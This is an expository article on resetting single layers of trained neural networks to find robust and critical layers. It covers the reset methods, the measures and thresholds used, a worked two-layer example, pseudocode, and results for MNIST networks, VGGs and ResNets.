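# Resetting Single Layers of Trained Neural Networks to Find Robust and Critical Layers

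## What it means to reset one layer of a trained network

Resetting a layer of a trained neural network means replacing that layer's trained weights with untrained ones and leaving every other layer unchanged. The experimenter then measures how well the altered network performs, without training it further. The replacement weights are either the random values the layer held before training or new random values of the same kind. Zhang, Bengio and Singer (2019) introduced the test in *Are All Layers Created Equal?* and ran it on image classifiers. They found that resetting some layers barely reduced accuracy, while resetting a single other layer lowered it to the level of random guessing. Other researchers have since applied the test to speech recognition and language models.

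### Layers, weights and training

A neural network computes its output in steps called layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, combines them using adjustable numbers called weights, and usually applies a simple nonlinear function to the result. The most common such function, the ReLU, turns negative numbers into zero. In a fully connected layer, every output depends on every input, with a separate weight for each pair of input and output. A convolutional layer applies the same small set of weights at each position in an image.

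MNIST is a standard collection of handwritten digits, each an image of 28 by 28 pixels. Suppose a network for it has three fully connected layers with 256 outputs each, followed by a final layer with ten outputs, one per digit. The first layer has 784 × 256 weights, or about 200,000. The second and third have 65,536 each, and the last has 2,560. Resetting the second layer discards about a fifth of the network's trained weights.

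Before training, a program sets the weights in every layer to random numbers. It draws them from a distribution that depends on the layer's type and its number of inputs and outputs, so that signals neither shrink to almost nothing nor grow too large as they pass through the network. The program then trains the network by gradient descent. At each step, it runs a batch of examples through the network, computes a loss (a number for how wrong the outputs are), calculates which direction to change each weight to lower the loss, and moves all the weights slightly in that direction. It repeats this many thousands of times. One full pass through the training data is called an epoch. The program can save copies of all the weights along the way, called checkpoints, and checkpoint 0 is the copy saved before the first step.

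Classification networks are usually judged by test error, the share of examples outside the training data that they get wrong. This should be compared with chance level, the error rate of random guessing. With ten equally common classes, chance level is 90%, so a network with 90% test error does no better than guessing. For ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in a thousand classes, chance level is 99.9%.

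Skip connections and normalization both matter a good deal for resets in modern networks. A skip connection carries the input of a group of layers, called a block, past those layers and adds it to their output. The block then computes $x + F(x)$, where a plain stack of layers would compute $F(x)$. If a reset turns $F$ into noise, $x$ still gets through. Residual networks (ResNets, a family of image classifiers) and transformers consist largely of such blocks. Normalization rescales the numbers inside the network to a standard range. Batch normalization does so using the mean and variance over a batch of examples. Zhang and colleagues left it out of their main experiments, accepting some loss of accuracy, to keep outside influences on the weights to a minimum.

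Blocks also make the word "layer" ambiguous, since a residual block contains several sets of weights. Chatterji, Neyshabur and Sedghi (2019) therefore use the term "module" in *The intriguing role of module criticality in the generalization of deep networks*. A module is a part of the network that performs one linear transformation on its inputs, such as a single convolution, and it excludes the nonlinear function that follows. In a plain stack, modules and layers are the same.

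### The two resets in symbols

Let a network have $D$ layers, where $\theta_d$ denotes the weights of layer $d$. The initial weights $\theta_d^0$ are drawn at random from a distribution $\mathcal{P}_d$. After $T$ epochs of training, the network's weights are $(\theta_1^T, \dots, \theta_D^T)$.

Re-initialization puts one layer $d$ back to its own starting values, $\theta_d^T \leftarrow \theta_d^0$. Layer $k$ of the altered network then has the weights

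$$\theta_k' = \begin{cases} \theta_k^0 & \text{if } k = d, \\ \theta_k^T & \text{if } k \neq d. \end{cases}$$

Re-randomization replaces the trained weights of layer $d$ with a fresh draw $\tilde\theta_d \sim \mathcal{P}_d$ instead of the initial weights $\theta_d^0$. The other layers again keep their trained weights.

In both cases the experimenter runs the mixed network on the test set without retraining it, records the error, restores the trained weights and moves on to the next layer. The procedure needs no gradients, and each layer takes about as much compute as one ordinary evaluation.

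Both $\theta_d^0$ and $\tilde\theta_d$ are random draws from the same distribution, and neither contains any information about the training data. However, the other layers began training alongside $\theta_d^0$, while $\tilde\theta_d$ played no part in their training. In the digit network described above, Zhang and colleagues could re-initialize any layer after the first with little harm, but re-randomizing any layer reduced accuracy to chance. A network can therefore work without a layer's trained values and still depend on the particular random values that layer started from.

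A more general form of re-initialization, often called rewinding, resets a layer to its weights at some checkpoint $t$, $\theta_d^T \leftarrow \theta_d^t$. Setting $t = 0$ gives re-initialization, and $t = T$ changes nothing. Testing checkpoints in between shows how early in training the layer had weights that work in the finished network.

Re-initialization requires checkpoint 0, which people who download a trained model often cannot get. Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Dahlqvist (2026), in *Data-Free Metrics Don't Work*, had this problem with published image models and the language model GPT-2, and used only re-randomization on them.

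### Robust and critical layers

A layer is robust if resetting it hardly reduces the network's performance, and critical if resetting it reduces performance a lot, often to chance. Zhang and colleagues acknowledged that no single threshold between the two suits every model and task, but they did not consider this a problem because the two types were clearly distinct in their results.

Later work casts some doubt on this division. In *How Do Training Methods Influence the Utilization of Vision Models?*, Gavrikov, Agnihotri and colleagues (2024) re-randomized layers in fifty image classifiers that shared an architecture and training data but differed in training method. Most layers fell between the two extremes. The results are not strictly comparable with those from 2019, since Gavrikov and colleagues measured changes in the network's output probabilities, which can shift even when accuracy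 doesn't. They also reset single layers, whereas the 2019 experiments on ResNets reset whole blocks. Still, it seems safer to treat "robust" and "critical" as two ends of a scale than as two distinct kinds of layer.

Here, a layer is "robust" if resetting its weights has little effect on the network's accuracy on unchanged inputs. In much of machine learning, the word instead describes a network that keeps giving correct answers when someone tampers with its input, for instance by adding noise to a picture. A network full of layers that are robust to resetting may still be very easy to fool with an altered image.

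### Origin and names

Zhang, Bengio and Singer, all then at Google, first circulated their paper in early 2019. Chiyuan Zhang presented it that year at *Identifying and Understanding Deep Learning Phenomena*, a workshop at ICML, one of the main machine learning conferences. The workshop's organizers, including Bengio, had asked for work that treats deep networks as natural phenomena, to be described precisely and then replicated or refuted. The paper fits that request because it reports an observation and offers some conjectures about its cause, without a theory that would have predicted it.

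The authors submitted the work to the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* in January 2020, and the journal published it in February 2022. The May 2019 text covers image classifiers of three kinds, which are fully connected networks, ResNets and VGGs (an older family of convolutional networks without skip connections). According to Mason-Williams and colleagues, the journal version adds transformers (including vision transformers), MLP-Mixers (an image architecture built from fully connected layers) and a language dataset.

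The central claim did not change through the revisions. In the journal abstract, Zhang, Bengio and Singer (2022) state that resetting robust layers to their initial values does not meaningfully hurt performance, and that in many cases these layers hardly change during training. Resetting a critical layer raises test error to roughly the level of random guessing.

The term for a layer that can be reset with little harm to the network's performance has changed. Zhang, Bengio and Singer (2019) used "robust", as opposed to "critical", in their workshop paper. The version dated 28 May 2019 replaced "robust" with "ambient", and the journal version went back to "robust". By then "ambient" had spread to other work, including *Exploring Heterogeneous Characteristics of Layers in ASR Models for More Efficient Training* (Zhou, Guliani and colleagues, 2021), a study of speech recognition at Google. Gavrikov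 and colleagues prefer "auxiliary", and Chatterji and colleagues write "non-critical".

As an early check on the finding, Chatterji and colleagues also rewound the modules of an 18-layer ResNet one at a time. Rewinding some modules again caused large damage, while rewinding most caused very little. The pattern looked similar when they changed either how the initial weights were drawn or the training algorithm, so the effect is unlikely to be specific to one training setup.

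### Why the result was unexpected

Gradient descent adjusts all the layers together, so the update to each layer depends on the current state of all the others. Throughout training, the layers above layer $d$ adapt to the output of layer $d$. Higher layers depend on more of the network, because their input has passed through every layer below them. Resetting a layer near the bottom therefore changes the input to every layer above it. From this, one would expect any network to collapse after resetting any one layer.

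That guess agrees with common experience. In *LayerShuffle*, Freiberger, Kun and colleagues (2024) assume that networks typically do not withstand having their layers pruned, replaced or shuffled at test time, and they devised training methods to make vision transformers tolerate these changes. Seven years after the first resets, Mason-Williams and colleagues still called the phenomenon "interesting and unexpected".

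This result had some precedent, though. Researchers had known since the late 1980s that large trained networks contain more weights than necessary. In 2016, Andreas Veit, Michael Wilber and Serge Belongie showed that one can delete individual blocks from a trained ResNet without much loss of accuracy. So a harmless reset is perhaps only mildly surprising in a block with a skip connection. It is harder to explain in the plain digit network, which has no skip connections. Everything the upper layers receive must pass through the reset layer, yet the network still classifies digits well.

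Theory about extremely wide networks offers another partial precedent. The weights in such networks barely move during training, so resetting them to their initial values should hardly matter. Zhang and colleagues saw something similar in many layers of networks of practical size, but they also found sharp differences from one layer to the next. Small weight movements alone would not explain these differences, since that effect should apply across the network. The new finding was that whole layers can have spare capacity while neighboring layers have none.

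### Pruning, deletion and retraining

Several other procedures resemble a layer reset closely enough to cause confusion.

Pruning removes weights from a trained network to make it smaller. It usually sets to zero the weights that some score marks as unimportant, and more training often follows to repair the damage. A reset targets a layer regardless of how important its individual weights look, and the network stays the same size. The two may well be connected, as Gavrikov and colleagues expect that one could prune layers of low criticality without much effect on performance. They suggested this as future work and did not test it.

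Deleting a layer is more drastic than resetting it, because a layer with random weights still computes something. It scrambles its input, but different inputs generally produce different outputs, which later layers may be able to use. *Rethinking the Value of Transformer Components* (2020), a study of machine translation, treats resetting weights to their initial values as a milder version of setting them to zero, since the initial values scatter around zero. How much milder depends on the architecture. In a block with a skip connection, zeroing the weights amounts to deleting the block, and the input passes through unchanged. Without skip connections, a layer of zeros produces the same output for every input and so loses all information about the example, whereas a random layer may preserve some. Deletion experiments are therefore most informative on networks with skip connections. For example,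 Bhojanapalli (2021), in *Understanding Robustness of Transformers for Image Classification*, found that vision transformers withstand the removal of almost any single layer. This makes it plausible that the same networks would also survive resets, but does not establish that they would, because a random block adds noise that deleting the block does not.

Layer resets are easily confused with methods that reset weights and then train again, because the two are described in nearly the same terms. The best known of these methods comes from the lottery ticket hypothesis of Jonathan Frankle and Michael Carbin. They pruned a trained network, returned the surviving weights to their initial values and trained the small network that remained, which could then reach high performance. *The Early Phase of Neural Network Training* (2020) recounts that this worked on fairly small networks, while deeper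 ones needed their weights rewound to a point slightly after the start of training. Such experiments measure how good a set of weights is as a starting point for learning. Whether a layer is critical depends on how the network performs immediately after the reset, so a critical layer would still be critical even if a few epochs of retraining restored performance completely.

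## Choosing the part to reset, the replacement weights and the measure

Researchers have made different choices about which part of the network to reset, what to replace it with, how to measure the damage and how much damage to call critical. Any of these choices can change a layer's label, so one study may call a layer robust and another may call it critical without the two disagreeing about any fact.

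### The part to reset

In a plain stack of layers, the experimenter has little choice about which kind of part to reset. In a residual network or a transformer, the experimenter can reset a whole block, as Zhang and colleagues did, or a single module inside it, as Chatterji and colleagues did. Zhou and colleagues reset entire encoder layers in Conformers, which are speech-recognition transformers with added convolutions. Each of those layers contains several modules with their own skip connections, and Zhou and colleagues suggested resetting individual modules as a next step. The translation experiments in *Rethinking the Value of Transformer Components* used a smaller part, the sub-layer, which is a single attention or feed-forward component.

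Resetting larger parts takes fewer tests and gives simpler plots. Maini, Mozer and colleagues (2023), in *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?*, grouped the layers of a 50-layer ResNet and a vision transformer by block for this reason. But when resetting a block ruins the network, any module in the block could be responsible. A block that tolerates a full reset may also contain a module that doesn't tolerate being reset alone, because the other modules keep their trained weights but receive input that never occurred in training. Their output could disrupt later layers more than the output of a fully random block would.

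Parts are easier to rank against each other when they are the same size, as the encoder layers in the standard Conformers are. In the digit network described earlier, the first layer has about 80 times as many weights as the last, so resetting it discards far more of what the network learned.

Most layers also have biases, which are adjustable numbers added to the outputs. These should normally be reset along with the weights, since trained biases left in place keep part of what the layer learned. Mason-Williams and colleagues redrew both from the same uniform distribution, between $-\sqrt{k}$ and $\sqrt{k}$, where $k$ is one divided by the number of inputs. For a first layer with 784 inputs, the range is about ±0.036.

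Normalization parameters are more awkward. A batch normalization step has a learned scale and shift, and it also keeps running averages of the mean and variance it saw during training, which it uses at test time. Those averages describe the outputs of the trained layer. After a reset the outputs have a different mean and variance, so the step rescales them wrongly, and this alone could cause the network to fail. The experimenter can refresh the averages by running training data through the altered network. That changes no weights, but it does let the network adjust to the reset, so the result is no longer a pure reset and the write-up should mention it. (Batch normalization also changes which layers are robust in the first place.)

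### The replacement weights

Each kind of replacement answers a somewhat different question.

| Replacement | Question it answers | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Initial values | Does the finished network need what this layer learned? | Checkpoint 0 from the same run |
| Values from checkpoint $t$ | How early did the layer have weights that work in the finished network? | Checkpoints saved during training |
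| Fresh random draw | Do the other layers depend on the particular values this layer started from? | The initialization distribution |
| Zeros | Does the network need any output from this part? | Nothing |
| Average of the neighboring layers | Can a blend of the adjacent layers do this layer's job? | Neighbors of the same shape |

"Initial values" can be misleading when a network was pretrained on one dataset and then fine-tuned on another. *What Makes Transfer Learning Work For Medical Images* (2022), for example, describes resetting single layers to their state before fine-tuning. For layers that began with pretrained weights, that state already contains a great deal of learning, so a harmless reset shows only that the network can do without the changes made in fine-tuning, not that random weights would have been good enough.

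Resetting a layer to freshly drawn random weights usually harms the network more than returning it to its initial values, though the gap varies widely. In the speech models, initial values typically gave slightly better results, but the pattern across layers was similar. Zhou and colleagues mostly reported the fresh draws, partly because they have a practical use. When many phones train a shared model, a server could send a random seed instead of a layer's weights, and each phone could regenerate the layer from the seed. The new weights have to match the original distribution in scale as well as shape. If they are ten times too large, the test mostly measures how well the network tolerates large weights.

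Setting a part to zero and resetting it to its initial values tend to identify the same parts as important, at least in translation transformers. *Rethinking the Value of Transformer Components* compares the damage from zeroing each sub-layer's output with how far its weights could move back toward their initial values before translation got worse. The two rankings mostly agreed. The main exception was the feed-forward sub-layers near the bottom of the decoder, the half of the network that writes the translation. Zeroing them or fully resetting them did a lot of harm, but mixing a modest share of the trained weights into the initial ones restored good performance, so they look fairly unimportant under a partial reset.

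Averaging the neighbors is the odd one out, because the replacement contains trained weights. Wietrzykowski (2026), in *Anatomical Heterogeneity in Transformer Language Models*, applied it to SmolLM2-135M, a small language model with 30 layers:

$$W_l \leftarrow \frac{W_{l-1} + W_{l+1}}{2}$$

A bad result from this test is hard to interpret because the damage may come from the averaging itself, even when the layer's function is not special. Two layers can compute nearly the same function with very different weights, for instance because the same internal units appear in a different order, and averaging then mixes unrelated units. *No Free Swap* (2026) reports such a case, in which two transformer layers gave nearly identical outputs when placed in the same position, yet averaging their weights did 51 times worse on KL divergence, a measure of how far the output probabilities have moved. The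 formula is also undefined for the first and last layers, which have only one neighbor each. Wietrzykowski nevertheless lists both at 0.0% damage and classes them as redundant, although adding noise to the last layer's weights raised perplexity (explained below) from about 23 to 1,289.

### A two-layer example

A network small enough to work out by hand shows how resetting a layer to its initial values can succeed when resetting it to a fresh random draw fails. The network should give a positive score to the input $A = (1, 0)$ and a negative score to $B = (0, 1)$. Its first layer has two ReLU units, and its output layer takes a weighted sum of their values. The numbers are invented but follow the pattern gradient descent would produce.

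Before training, the weights are

$$W^0 = \begin{pmatrix} 0.2 & 0.5 \\ 0.6 & 0.1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad v^0 = (1, -1).$$

Input $A$ picks out the first column of $W^0$, so the units output $(0.2, 0.6)$ and the score is $0.2 - 0.6 = -0.4$. Input $B$ gets $0.5 - 0.1 = 0.4$. Both answers are wrong. After training, the weights are

$$W^T = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 0 \\ 0 & 3 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad v^T = (1.2, -1.1).$$

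Now $A$ produces $(3, 0)$ and scores 3.6, while $B$ produces $(0, 3)$ and scores −3.3, so the network classifies both correctly. The four mixtures below, starting with the trained network, use the same arithmetic.

| First layer | Output weights | Score of $A$ | Score of $B$ | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | Trained, (1.2, −1.1) | 3.6 | −3.3 | Both |
| Trained | Initial, (1, −1) | 3 | −3 | Both |
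| Trained | Fresh, (−0.4, 0.7) | −1.2 | 2.1 | Neither |
| Initial | Trained, (1.2, −1.1) | −0.42 | 0.49 | Neither |

The output layer is robust to re-initialization but fails under this fresh draw, and the first layer is critical. This is because the first layer adapted to the particular random values that the output weights started with. Those values were $+1$ and $-1$, so the first layer could raise the score of $A$ only by making the first unit respond more to $A$ and the second unit respond less. For $B$ it had to do the opposite. Training made these changes in the first layer, and the output weights barely needed to move.

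Had the output weights started at $(-0.4, 0.7)$, the same process would have pushed $A$ toward the second unit and $B$ toward the first. That network would have worked just as well, and resetting its output layer to $(-0.4, 0.7)$ would probably have done little harm. The fresh values fail here only because the first layer learned to work with different ones.

### The measure

Test error, the usual measure for classifiers, is easy to interpret, but it counts only whether the top answer is right. In the two-layer example, resetting the output weights to their initial values leaves the error at zero but shrinks the scores from 3.6 and −3.3 to 3 and −3. The logistic loss, a standard two-class loss that falls as the network becomes more confident in correct answers, rises from about 0.032 to 0.049. This increase counts as damage only if someone uses the network's confidence.

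In real networks, error and loss can rank layers differently. Mason-Williams and colleagues trained 100 digit classifiers, each with five fully connected layers of 512 units and an output layer, and re-initialized each layer in turn. Before re-initialization, the networks averaged 96.8% accuracy.

| Layer re-initialized | Change in accuracy (points) | Change in loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −39.9 | +1.23 |
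| 2 | −6.3 | +0.29 |
| 3 | −1.9 | +0.30 |
| 4 | −1.4 | +0.32 |
| 5 | −1.7 | +0.36 |
| 6 (output) | −7.0 | +0.52 |

Layer 4 is the safest to reset as measured by accuracy, with layer 2 clearly worse, whereas layer 2 is the safest as measured by loss. Resetting layer 4 rarely changes the predicted digit, but it lowers the geometric mean probability of the correct digit by about 27%, since $e^{-0.32} \approx 0.73$.

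Accuracy also hides differences among badly damaged networks, because it stops falling at around chance. Re-randomizing any of these six layers lowered accuracy by about 87 percentage points, so all six were equally critical by that measure. Loss, however, rose by about 2.3 for each of the top three layers and by 3.7 for the first layer. A network that gives every digit the same probability has a loss of $\ln 10 \approx 2.30$, so the larger rise means that the network was often confident in a wrong digit.

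Researchers usually score language models by perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token (a word or piece of a word). A model that gives every token in its vocabulary equal probability has a perplexity equal to the vocabulary's size, and one that gives the correct tokens very low probability can have a much higher perplexity. Percentage increases in perplexity can therefore be very large. The largest single-layer figure in Wietrzykowski's table is a rise of 63,419%, which corresponds to an increase in loss of about 6.5, while a doubling of perplexity corresponds to an increase of 0.69. An increase of 6.5 is still severe damage, but the loss is easier to compare across layers.

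Other tasks use other scores. Zhou and colleagues used word error rate, the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words in the correct transcript. The translation experiments used BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations, and capped the drop from zeroing a sub-layer at 10% of the full model's score so that a few very large drops wouldn't dominate the results. With a full score of 27.56, every drop above about 2.8 points counts the same. The cap works for finding unimportant parts, but it hides differences among critical ones. In *Analysing Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents Trained with Domain Randomisation* (2019), Dai, Arulkumaran and colleagues reset layers in agents that control simulated robot arms, where the natural score is success at the task. A small error can move the arm into an unfamiliar position and lead to more errors, so damage may build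 up, which cannot happen when a network labels separate images.

The choice between training and test data often makes little difference. Chatterji and colleagues mostly used training error, and found similar trends in training loss and test error. The choice matters when a layer may store facts about individual training examples. Maini and colleagues randomly mislabeled 10% of their training images and measured accuracy separately on the mislabeled and correctly labeled images. Even if a reset erased every memorized false label and did nothing else, overall training accuracy would fall by only ten points, and test accuracy might not fall at all.

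Comparing the altered network's answers with the original's can also help, because two networks can have the same accuracy but be wrong about different examples. This hardly happened in the digit classifiers. With layer 4 re-initialized, the network gave the same answer as before on about 97% of the test images.

### The threshold

The sharp contrast between layers that let Zhang and colleagues do without a threshold does not always appear. It is less clear in the digit classifiers of Mason-Williams and colleagues, even though these closely resemble the networks that first showed the effect. Re-initializing the first layer leaves accuracy at about 57%, which is very poor for this task but far above the 10% expected from guessing. Re-initializing layer 2 or layer 6 lowers accuracy by six or seven points, and whether to call these layers robust or critical is largely a matter of judgment.

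Some researchers have therefore set explicit limits. *Rethinking the Value of Transformer Components* allows a drop of 0.5 BLEU, because a drop of that size generally indicates a significant loss on its benchmarks. Wietrzykowski sorts layers by the rise in perplexity: redundant below 10%, minor from 10%, important from 30% and critical from 100%. Such limits make the labels reproducible, but they also separate layers that are practically the same. On a test set of only ten sentences, one layer of SmolLM2 is redundant at 9.4% and another is minor at 11.1%. The order of those two layers would probably change with different sentences.

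To compare tasks with different chance levels, one can express the damage as a share of the distance to chance:

$$s_d = \frac{E_d - E_{\text{full}}}{E_{\text{chance}} - E_{\text{full}}}$$

Here $E_d$ is the error after resetting layer $d$ and $E_{\text{full}}$ is the error of the intact network. A harmless reset gives 0 and a reset that reduces the network to guessing gives 1. In the digit classifiers, the first layer scores 0.46, the second 0.07 and the fourth 0.02. The measure still requires a cutoff, but a given cutoff means roughly the same thing with ten classes as with a thousand.

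A measured drop also has to be larger than chance variation. One source of this variation is the random draw of new weights. If the output weights in the two-layer example come from a distribution symmetric around zero, a quarter of all draws have the right signs and classify both inputs correctly, another quarter get both wrong, and the rest get one right. A single draw could therefore make the layer look robust or critical. Real layers have far more weights, so a lucky draw is much less likely, but Mason-Williams and colleagues still used ten draws per layer in their large image and language models. Re-initialization doesn't have this variation because each run has only one set of initial values.

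Training is the other source of variation. Ten draws in one trained network show how that network responds, but not whether the same layer would be critical in a network trained from a different random seed. Testing that requires training more networks. Zhou and colleagues trained each speech model five times and plotted the mean and range, and Maini and colleagues averaged their ResNet results over three seeds.

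An average over runs should be reported with the spread between runs. For the first layer of the digit classifiers, Mason-Williams and colleagues report an average drop of 39.9 points with a standard error of 0.94, which measures the precision of that average. With 100 networks, it implies a standard deviation of about 9 points between individual networks, so a single run could easily have shown a drop of 30 or 50 points. The intact networks varied much less, with a standard deviation of roughly 0.6 points. Even the mildest reset causes a drop of 1.4 points, which is more than the usual difference between two training runs, so resetting a "robust" layer still does a little harm.

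### The procedure

The pseudocode below covers re-initialization, rewinding and re-randomization. A "part" is whatever unit the experimenter has chosen, including its biases.

```
for each training seed:
    build the network and save all weights as W[0]
    train it, saving W[t] at each chosen checkpoint t
    save the final weights as W[T]
    switch the network to test mode
    base = measure(network, data)

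    for each part p:
        for each checkpoint t, starting with t = 0:
            copy W[t] into part p only
            record(seed, p, t, measure(network, data) - base)
            copy W[T] back into part p

        repeat for the chosen number of draws:
            fill part p from its initialization distribution
            record(seed, p, "fresh", measure(network, data) - base)
            copy W[T] back into part p

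    check that measure(network, data) still equals base

for each part p and each replacement:
    average over draws within each seed
    report the mean and spread across seeds
```

Test mode turns off dropout, which randomly zeroes units during training, and stops batch normalization from updating its running averages. If those averages keep changing, copying the trained weights back will not fully restore the network, and each reset will affect the result of the next. The check at the end of each run detects this mistake.

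Testing six layers, each with one checkpoint and ten fresh draws, takes 66 evaluations per trained network, plus one for the baseline and one for the final check. For small networks, most of the time goes to training networks from the extra seeds.

Zhang and colleagues showed most of their results as heatmaps, with one cell for each layer and checkpoint. They noted that close values are hard to tell apart by color and added line plots of the same data. A heatmap is enough to find a layer whose reset reduces the network to guessing, but readers need a line plot or a table to see a difference of one or two points.

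## Which layers are critical in image classifiers

The location of an image classifier's critical layers depends mainly on its architecture. In plain stacks of layers they are near the input, while in ResNets they occur throughout the network, often where the image representation changes size. Most of the evidence comes from 2019 experiments by Zhang and colleagues on MNIST, ImageNet and CIFAR10, a collection of small color photographs in ten classes such as cats and trucks.

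Every network trained for 100 epochs by gradient descent with momentum, in which each step partly continues in the direction of earlier steps. Most batches held 128 images, and the step size fell to a fifth of its value at epochs 30, 60 and 90. The main runs used neither batch normalization nor weight decay, which pulls all weights slightly toward zero at every step. Weight decay would move even layers that otherwise stayed unchanged, making the comparison with initial values less clear. On ImageNet, leaving out both raised the test error of a 50-layer ResNet from 25.0% to 34.8%, so the main results describe less accurate networks than people normally use.

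### Fully connected networks

In the digit network with three layers of 256 units, only the first layer was critical under re-initialization, while every layer was critical under re-randomization. Zhang and colleagues found the same pattern in a network with five such layers, whether they measured test error or test loss.

They suggest that the first layer does most of the separating of the digits and the upper layers act as random projections. Once the first layer has separated a 3 from an 8, a wide random layer above it tends to keep them apart, and the trained layers can use the random layer's output as long as they have adapted to its particular weights.

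Mason-Williams and colleagues found that when they reset a layer of their digit classifiers to its initial weights, its units were mostly active for the same images as in the trained layer. A layer given new random weights agreed with the trained one much less, and accuracy fell as the disagreement grew. They also tested a hybrid layer that combined new random magnitudes with the sign each weight had at the start of training. It behaved more like the trained layer and gave better accuracy than a layer with fully random weights. The rest of the network therefore seems to depend in large part on the pattern of positive and negative weights, which training leaves mostly unchanged.

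Zhang and colleagues doubted that the first layer is critical simply because it receives the largest updates. They thought this would produce a gradual change from layer to layer, but they saw a sharp break after the first. The distance each layer's weights had moved didn't clearly match the pattern either.

### Width and task difficulty

To see how spare capacity affects the result, Zhang and colleagues varied the number of units per layer in their fully connected networks. They re-initialized one layer at a time, excluding the first, and averaged the rise in test error, repeating each experiment with five random seeds. On MNIST, every layer mattered in narrow networks, but the upper layers became more robust as the networks became wider.

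Part of this is probably statistical. Each unit in a layer sums one contribution from every unit below it. If a reset disturbs those contributions more or less independently, the disturbances partly cancel, and their size relative to the total shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt{H}$ for a layer of $H$ units. Making the layer four times as wide would halve this relative size. Real disturbances are not independent, so this is only a rough guide.

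The same experiment on CIFAR10 showed a similar but weaker trend. Zhang and colleagues concluded that more layers need trained weights when the task is harder. CIFAR10 is a reasonable comparison to MNIST because both have ten classes and a similar number of training images, but the datasets differ in more than difficulty. A CIFAR10 image consists of 3,072 numbers (32 by 32 pixels in three colors) and an MNIST image of 784, so the first layer has about four times as many weights for CIFAR10 at the same width. The training program also randomly shifted and flipped the CIFAR10 images. Zhang and colleagues warned that robustness is hard to compare directly across the two tasks.

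A cleaner comparison would keep the same images and make only the labels harder to learn. Chatterji and colleagues came close by training one 18-layer ResNet on the correct CIFAR10 labels and another with 20% of the labels randomly corrupted. The network trained on corrupted labels was more critical overall by their graded measure, which agrees with the 2019 conclusion. However, they also turned off weight decay and random flipping for that network.

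### VGG networks

VGGs are much deeper than the digit networks, and Zhang and colleagues found many sensitive layers in the ones they trained on CIFAR10. As in the digit networks, the critical layers were near the input, and the layers near the output were robust to re-initialization.

Size alone probably doesn't make a layer critical. In the digit network, the critical first layer is also the largest, with 60% of all the weights. But in a standard VGG, the first convolution has only 1,728 weights (64 filters of 3 by 3 positions over three colors), while a convolution in the upper part of the network has about 2.4 million. The VGG layers that tolerate a reset have by far the most weights.

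Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016), in *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, deleted layers instead of re-initializing them. They trained a 15-layer VGG on CIFAR10 with 128 channels in every layer, so that they could remove any layer and connect its neighbors directly. Deleting any single layer reduced accuracy to chance, a much worse result than re-initialization gave. A VGG therefore needs its upper layers, even though it can work without their learned weights. After a deletion, the next layer receives a kind of input that it never received in training, whereas after a re-initialization it receives the output of the same random weights that it started training with.

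### The stages of a ResNet

The critical parts of a ResNet are spread along its whole length, and its architecture explains much of the pattern. A standard ResNet begins with an ordinary convolution, which Zhang and colleagues call stage 0, followed by four stages of residual blocks and a final linear layer that produces one score per class. From each residual stage to the next, the image representation shrinks in height and width while the number of channels (feature maps) doubles.

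Within a stage, a block's input and output have the same shape, so the block can add $x$ itself to $F(x)$. This is called an identity skip connection. The first block of a stage has to change the shape, which makes adding $x$ directly impossible. Its skip connection therefore contains a convolution $S$ with weights of its own, and the block computes

$$y = S(x) + F(x).$$

Zhang and colleagues reset whole blocks, so resetting the first block of a stage replaces $S$ as well as $F$, and nothing reaches the rest of the network without passing through untrained weights. Resetting a later block leaves the route for $x$ intact. They found that each stage behaved like a small plain network, with its sensitive part at the beginning and robust blocks after it. (Stage 1 can be an exception, because in some versions its first block has no change of shape to make.)

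The later blocks are not robust in every ResNet. In the 18-layer ResNet on ImageNet, many blocks with identity skip connections were sensitive too. That network has little spare capacity because it has only two blocks per stage and must distinguish a thousand classes. Deeper networks were less sensitive, as the averages below show. Zhang and colleagues re-initialized one block at a time in each network. The last column, calculated from their figures, gives the rise in error as a share of the gap between the trained network's error and chance.

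| Dataset and network | Test error, full model (%) | Average test error, one block re-initialized (%) | Share of distance to chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10, ResNet50 | 8.40 | 9.77 ± 1.38 | 1.7% |
| CIFAR10, ResNet152 | 8.54 | 8.74 | 0.2% |
| ImageNet, ResNet50 | 34.74 | 38.54 ± 5.36 | 5.8% |
| ImageNet, ResNet152 | 31.74 | 32.42 | 1.0% |

These averages leave out the first block of every stage, where much of the damage occurs. The remaining blocks are the ones we would expect to be robust, so resetting a randomly chosen block would do much more damage on average than these figures suggest.

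Even the remaining blocks seem to vary widely in importance. For the 50-layer ResNet on ImageNet, resetting one of them raises the error by 3.80 points on average, with a spread of 5.36 points. Resets seldom lower the error, so a spread larger than the average suggests that resetting a few blocks causes most of the damage while resetting others causes almost none. In the 152-layer network, 36 of the 50 blocks are in stage 3, so about three quarters of the blocks in its average come from that stage. Its low figures mainly show that resetting one block in a long row of similar blocks does little harm.

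Still, the two comparisons in the table show the same trends as the results for fully connected networks. The damage is smaller in the deeper network on both datasets, and about four times as large on ImageNet as on CIFAR10 at the same depth.

### Why residual blocks survive fresh random weights

Residual blocks that tolerated re-initialization in these experiments also tolerated re-randomization. The final linear layer tolerated re-initialization too, but re-randomizing it ruined the network's performance, as it does for any layer of the digit classifier. The final layer has no skip connection, so every class score has to come from its new weights, which assign features to classes at random.

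Zhang and colleagues suggest that in a robust block the identity skip connection dominates, meaning that $x$ is much larger than $F(x)$. A little arithmetic shows how much this matters. Suppose a reset turns $F(x)$ into noise that is $r$ times as long as $x$ and at right angles to it, as random vectors with many entries nearly are. The squared length of the output is then $1 + r^2$ times that of $x$, and the share that still comes from $x$ is

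$$\frac{1}{1 + r^2}.$$

The share is 80% when $r = 0.5$ and 20% when $r = 2$. A skip connection protects the network only if the random block's output stays fairly small.

In another experiment, they measured the effect in ResNets with separate layers for changes of shape, so that every residual block had an identity skip connection. For each prediction, they chose a stage at random and gave one of its blocks random weights. In a network with two stages of four blocks each, average accuracy on CIFAR10 fell from 91.05% to 89.45%. With four such stages, it fell only from 90.08% to 89.64%.

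The deletion results fit this account. Veit and colleagues removed single blocks from a 110-layer ResNet with 54 blocks, trained on CIFAR10 with a standard procedure. Most removals caused no noticeable change in error. The exceptions were the blocks that shrink the image representation, whose removal had a modest effect. This effect was larger in a 200-layer network on ImageNet. Deleting one of these blocks removed $F$ but kept the trained $S$. This is probably why the damage was milder than when Zhang and colleagues reset the first block of a stage.

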